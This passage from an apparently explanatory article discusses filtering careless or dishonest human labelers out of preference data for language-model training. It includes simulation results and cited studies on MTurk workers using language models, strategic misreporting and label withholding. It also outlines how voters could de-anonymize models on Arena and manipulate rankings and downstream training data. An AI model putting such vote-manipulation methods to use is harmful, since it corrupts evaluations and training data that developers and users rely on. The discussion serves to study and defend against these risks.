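They simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each, using a reward model to make the attentive choices. They estimated each user's attentiveness, kept the most attentive 80% and trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO. The table gives win rates over the untrained model. The last column gives the win rates from filtering by users' true attentiveness instead.

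| Models that wrote the answers | μ | All users | Filtered users | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and itself | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

A second set of tests used two collections of prompts and two mixes of users. Filtering raised the win rate by 4 to 6 points in three of the four combinations and by 1 point in the other. The simulated users behaved exactly as the formula assumes, so the results show that the method can identify careless users if real users are careless in the same way.

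The formula doesn't account for labelers with an agenda, so a user who votes dishonestly on only one subject will look attentive and pass the filter. The filter may also exclude an expert whose sincere preference for the smaller model's concise style looks like carelessness.

### How often people really do this

Carelessness is much better documented than steering. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) gave workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a summarization task and estimated that 33–46% of them had used a language model to do it. That task asked for text rather than preferences, but workers comparing answers have the same motive to finish faster for the same pay. These workers don't care how the model turns out. Repeated questions, peer prediction and attentiveness filters address their behavior, which a median across labelers was not designed to do.

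Public leaderboards offer a clearer motive for steering, since a high rank brings a company attention and customers. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, hides the models' names until after the vote, but a voter who can recognize a model can still favor it. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker could identify which model had written an answer with over 95% accuracy, and that roughly a thousand votes could change the ranking. They tested the attack on an offline simulation of the site, so their result shows that vote manipulation is feasible but not how often it happens. Manipulated votes could also affect training, because developers such as NVIDIA have used Arena votes as preference data. A company that votes repeatedly for its own product is closer to an attacker than to a labeler with a sincere preference. It may control many accounts, and a median fails once those accounts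 outnumber everyone else's.

The evidence is thinnest for the case that Kleine Buening and colleagues study, in which individual labelers misreport their preferences to pull a language model toward their own views. Their paper presents this as a possibility and cites no documented instance. The incentive is often weak, because a hired labeler may never use the finished model and one vote among thousands has little effect on it. It would be stronger for a small panel that writes a model's rules on a contested subject, where each member has influence and cares about the outcome.

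Labelers may also withhold labels to protect their income rather than to influence the model's views. *The Human-AI Substitution game* (Yan and Zhang, 2024) analyzes a labeler who is paid per label and whom the finished model will replace. Such a labeler can gain by declining to label informative examples, because slower learning means more paid work. This result is also theoretical.

Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by asking two randomly assigned groups to compare the same answers. They would tell one group that their choices will shape a model they are going to use, and the other that their choices are only for a survey. More extreme choices in the first group would suggest exaggeration, although people might also pay closer attention when the result affects them. Asking both groups some questions with known answers would help to distinguish exaggeration from closer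 attention.
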